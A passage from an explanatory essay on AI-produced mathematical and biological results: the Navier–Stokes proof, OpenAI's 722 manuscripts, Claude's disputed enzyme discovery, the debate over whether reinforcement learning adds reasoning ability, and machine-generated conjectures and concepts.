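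Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but so far they have learned little from it. Specialists had wanted new ways of understanding complicated flows much more than a yes or no answer. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford finds it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Stiegler separated checking a proof, which a machine can do, from accepting an interpretation, which he thought only people can do. The computer has checked this proof, but the work of interpretation has hardly begun.

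### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort had needed thousands of agents. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like Navier–Stokes, is a Clay prize problem. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, and people edited that manuscript to make it readable.

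International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

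This time OpenAI disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family covers one problem, roughly 9 per cent of the attempts led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing. The true rate could be higher or lower, because a family may cover several problems and the company decided which results were significant. It did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the prompts contained.

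According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, and the rest depend on people to check them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's estimate that it published about half of the results without full verification. Specialists had barely started reading the papers, so a withdrawal rate of three in 722 doesn't yet show that errors are rare.

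Reactions ranged from admiration to anger that a company had handed researchers hundreds of unreviewed papers at once. The Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The answers to problems on Bloom's list matter more than the headline total, because an outsider had judged those problems important before the release.

### A disputed enzyme

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search through public DNA data for unfamiliar relatives of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. The Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* says the agents narrowed 3,500 candidate systems down to 20 and wrote a report on each.

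One agent found a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then built the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. The headline in The Financial Express calls the system a gene-editing tool, which is premature because nobody knows what it does.

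The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims novelty for the repeats and a second protein of unknown function. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that no outside scientists had reviewed the work when it appeared, and that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

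A few days later, an expert at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery by itself. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. If Claude's training data included those conversations, the agents may have repeated unpublished human research. If not, the agents reached the result independently, and it was new to Claude even though the Danish team had already found it.

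Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Buckmaster's complaint about Codex raises the same problem. When scientists do their daily work inside a company's product, a model might have learned from their private drafts as well as from published papers. Only the company can then show that a result was absent from the training data, which it could do by letting an independent auditor search that data for the team's notes.

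### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

Even a real discovery does not show where the model's ability to make it came from. Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers, may give a model new ways to solve problems, or it may only make the model more likely to give answers it could already have given before this training.

Researchers try to decide between these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

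pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with two problems. The base model solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. These are their average scores:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
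| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, while reducing the range of what it can solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many attempts. The base models also already gave some probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning do not create new patterns of reasoning, though training a model to imitate a stronger one did add some.

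A first reply was that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. The answers in one popular American mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right, and the trained model then kept its lead. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem by reading some of the solutions and including programming tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests.

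Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. After longer and more varied training, their small model solved some tasks that the base model had failed on every attempt. In a more controlled experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each one separately. When they rewarded the model for combining two operations, it also learned to combine more than two, which it had not practised. Training it to copy correct examples of combinations worked much less well.

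The result about combinations seems the most informative, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned beforehand. It suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a new skill from old ones when the task requires it, and that many ordinary training problems don't require it. Boden counts combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways as one kind of creativity, so combining old skills is not a trivial achievement.

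Asking whether an answer was already in the base model is also a flawed test. A base model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce every proof. If an answer has a probability of one in a million, a person would need about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it once. If training raises that probability to one in two, calling this a change in likelihood is accurate but leaves out that nobody would otherwise have found the answer.

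Many attempts can still show roughly what a particular set of models can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs of GPT-5 and contemporary models on 290 hard mathematics problems. Together, the runs solved 165 of them, or 57 per cent, and Epoch expected the total to level off below 70 per cent however many runs it added. This estimate applies only to those models and those ways of running them.

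Without training its language model any further, FunSearch found a layout the model would almost certainly never have produced in one attempt. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about reinforcement learning, a system that adds an evaluator and a memory to a model can produce results that the model could not produce by itself.

### Who asks the question

People had posed the cap set problem, the Erdős problems and the Navier–Stokes problem long before language models existed, and a formal check determined what counted as an answer. A defender of Stiegler can accept that all these proofs are new and still say that the machines were working to a standard they had been given.

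The agents had more freedom in the enzyme search. Anthropic's researchers asked for interesting, uncharacterised enzymes, and the agents decided which leads to pursue. Their finding raises the question of what this system is for, which few biologists were asking before. But the researchers had chosen the family of enzymes, and they value the repeats because biologists had already learned from CRISPR to look for them.

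Mathematicians have worked on questions produced by computer programs. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz, of the University of Houston, wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures about networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that the average number of steps between two points is never larger than the size of the largest group of points with no line between any two of them. Fan Chung published a proof in 1988, and several other mathematicians, including Erdős, also worked on Graffiti's conjectures. Fajtlowicz had decided which quantities the program could compare and how it should discard dull conjectures, but nobody had asked the question Chung answered until a calculation produced it.

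New concepts have usually come from people examining what a machine had learned. Around 2020, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that programs could sort elliptic curves, equations important in number theory, more accurately than expected. While looking for the reason with a student, Alexey Pozdnyakov, they averaged data from thousands of curves and saw waves that no theory had predicted. They named the waves murmurations, after the shapes flocks of starlings make, and other number theorists have since proved theorems about them. The programs had picked up this regularity with no indication that it was interesting.

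Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts inside a machine more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, and searched its internal activity for patterns that affected its moves but were missing from human games. Four grandmasters who studied positions chosen to illustrate these patterns got better at solving new positions of the same kind. The machine had the concepts before people learned them, though they served the existing goal of winning at chess.

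Murmurations and the chess concepts changed how some people think, which a proof alone does not necessarily do, but they did not change what people were trying to achieve. Among the recent results, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture may come closest to changing people's aims. OpenAI says it has already inspired further work, but it is too early to tell whether mathematicians will use it as a tool or change the questions they ask because of it.

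The Navier–Stokes proof might also contain something of this kind. The agents had to invent intermediate goals for one another, and in mathematics such goals sometimes come to matter more than the problem they were meant to help solve. Much of algebraic number theory came from attempts to solve older problems, including Fermat's last theorem. Someone would have to read the 166 pages closely to find such an idea.

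Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, worries about the supply of such ideas. In remarks quoted by Willison, he says that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Martínez-Zoroa's method was public for years before the agents used it. If a doctoral student with an unusual approach keeps it private until she has finished, neither her colleagues nor AI systems can build on it in the meantime.
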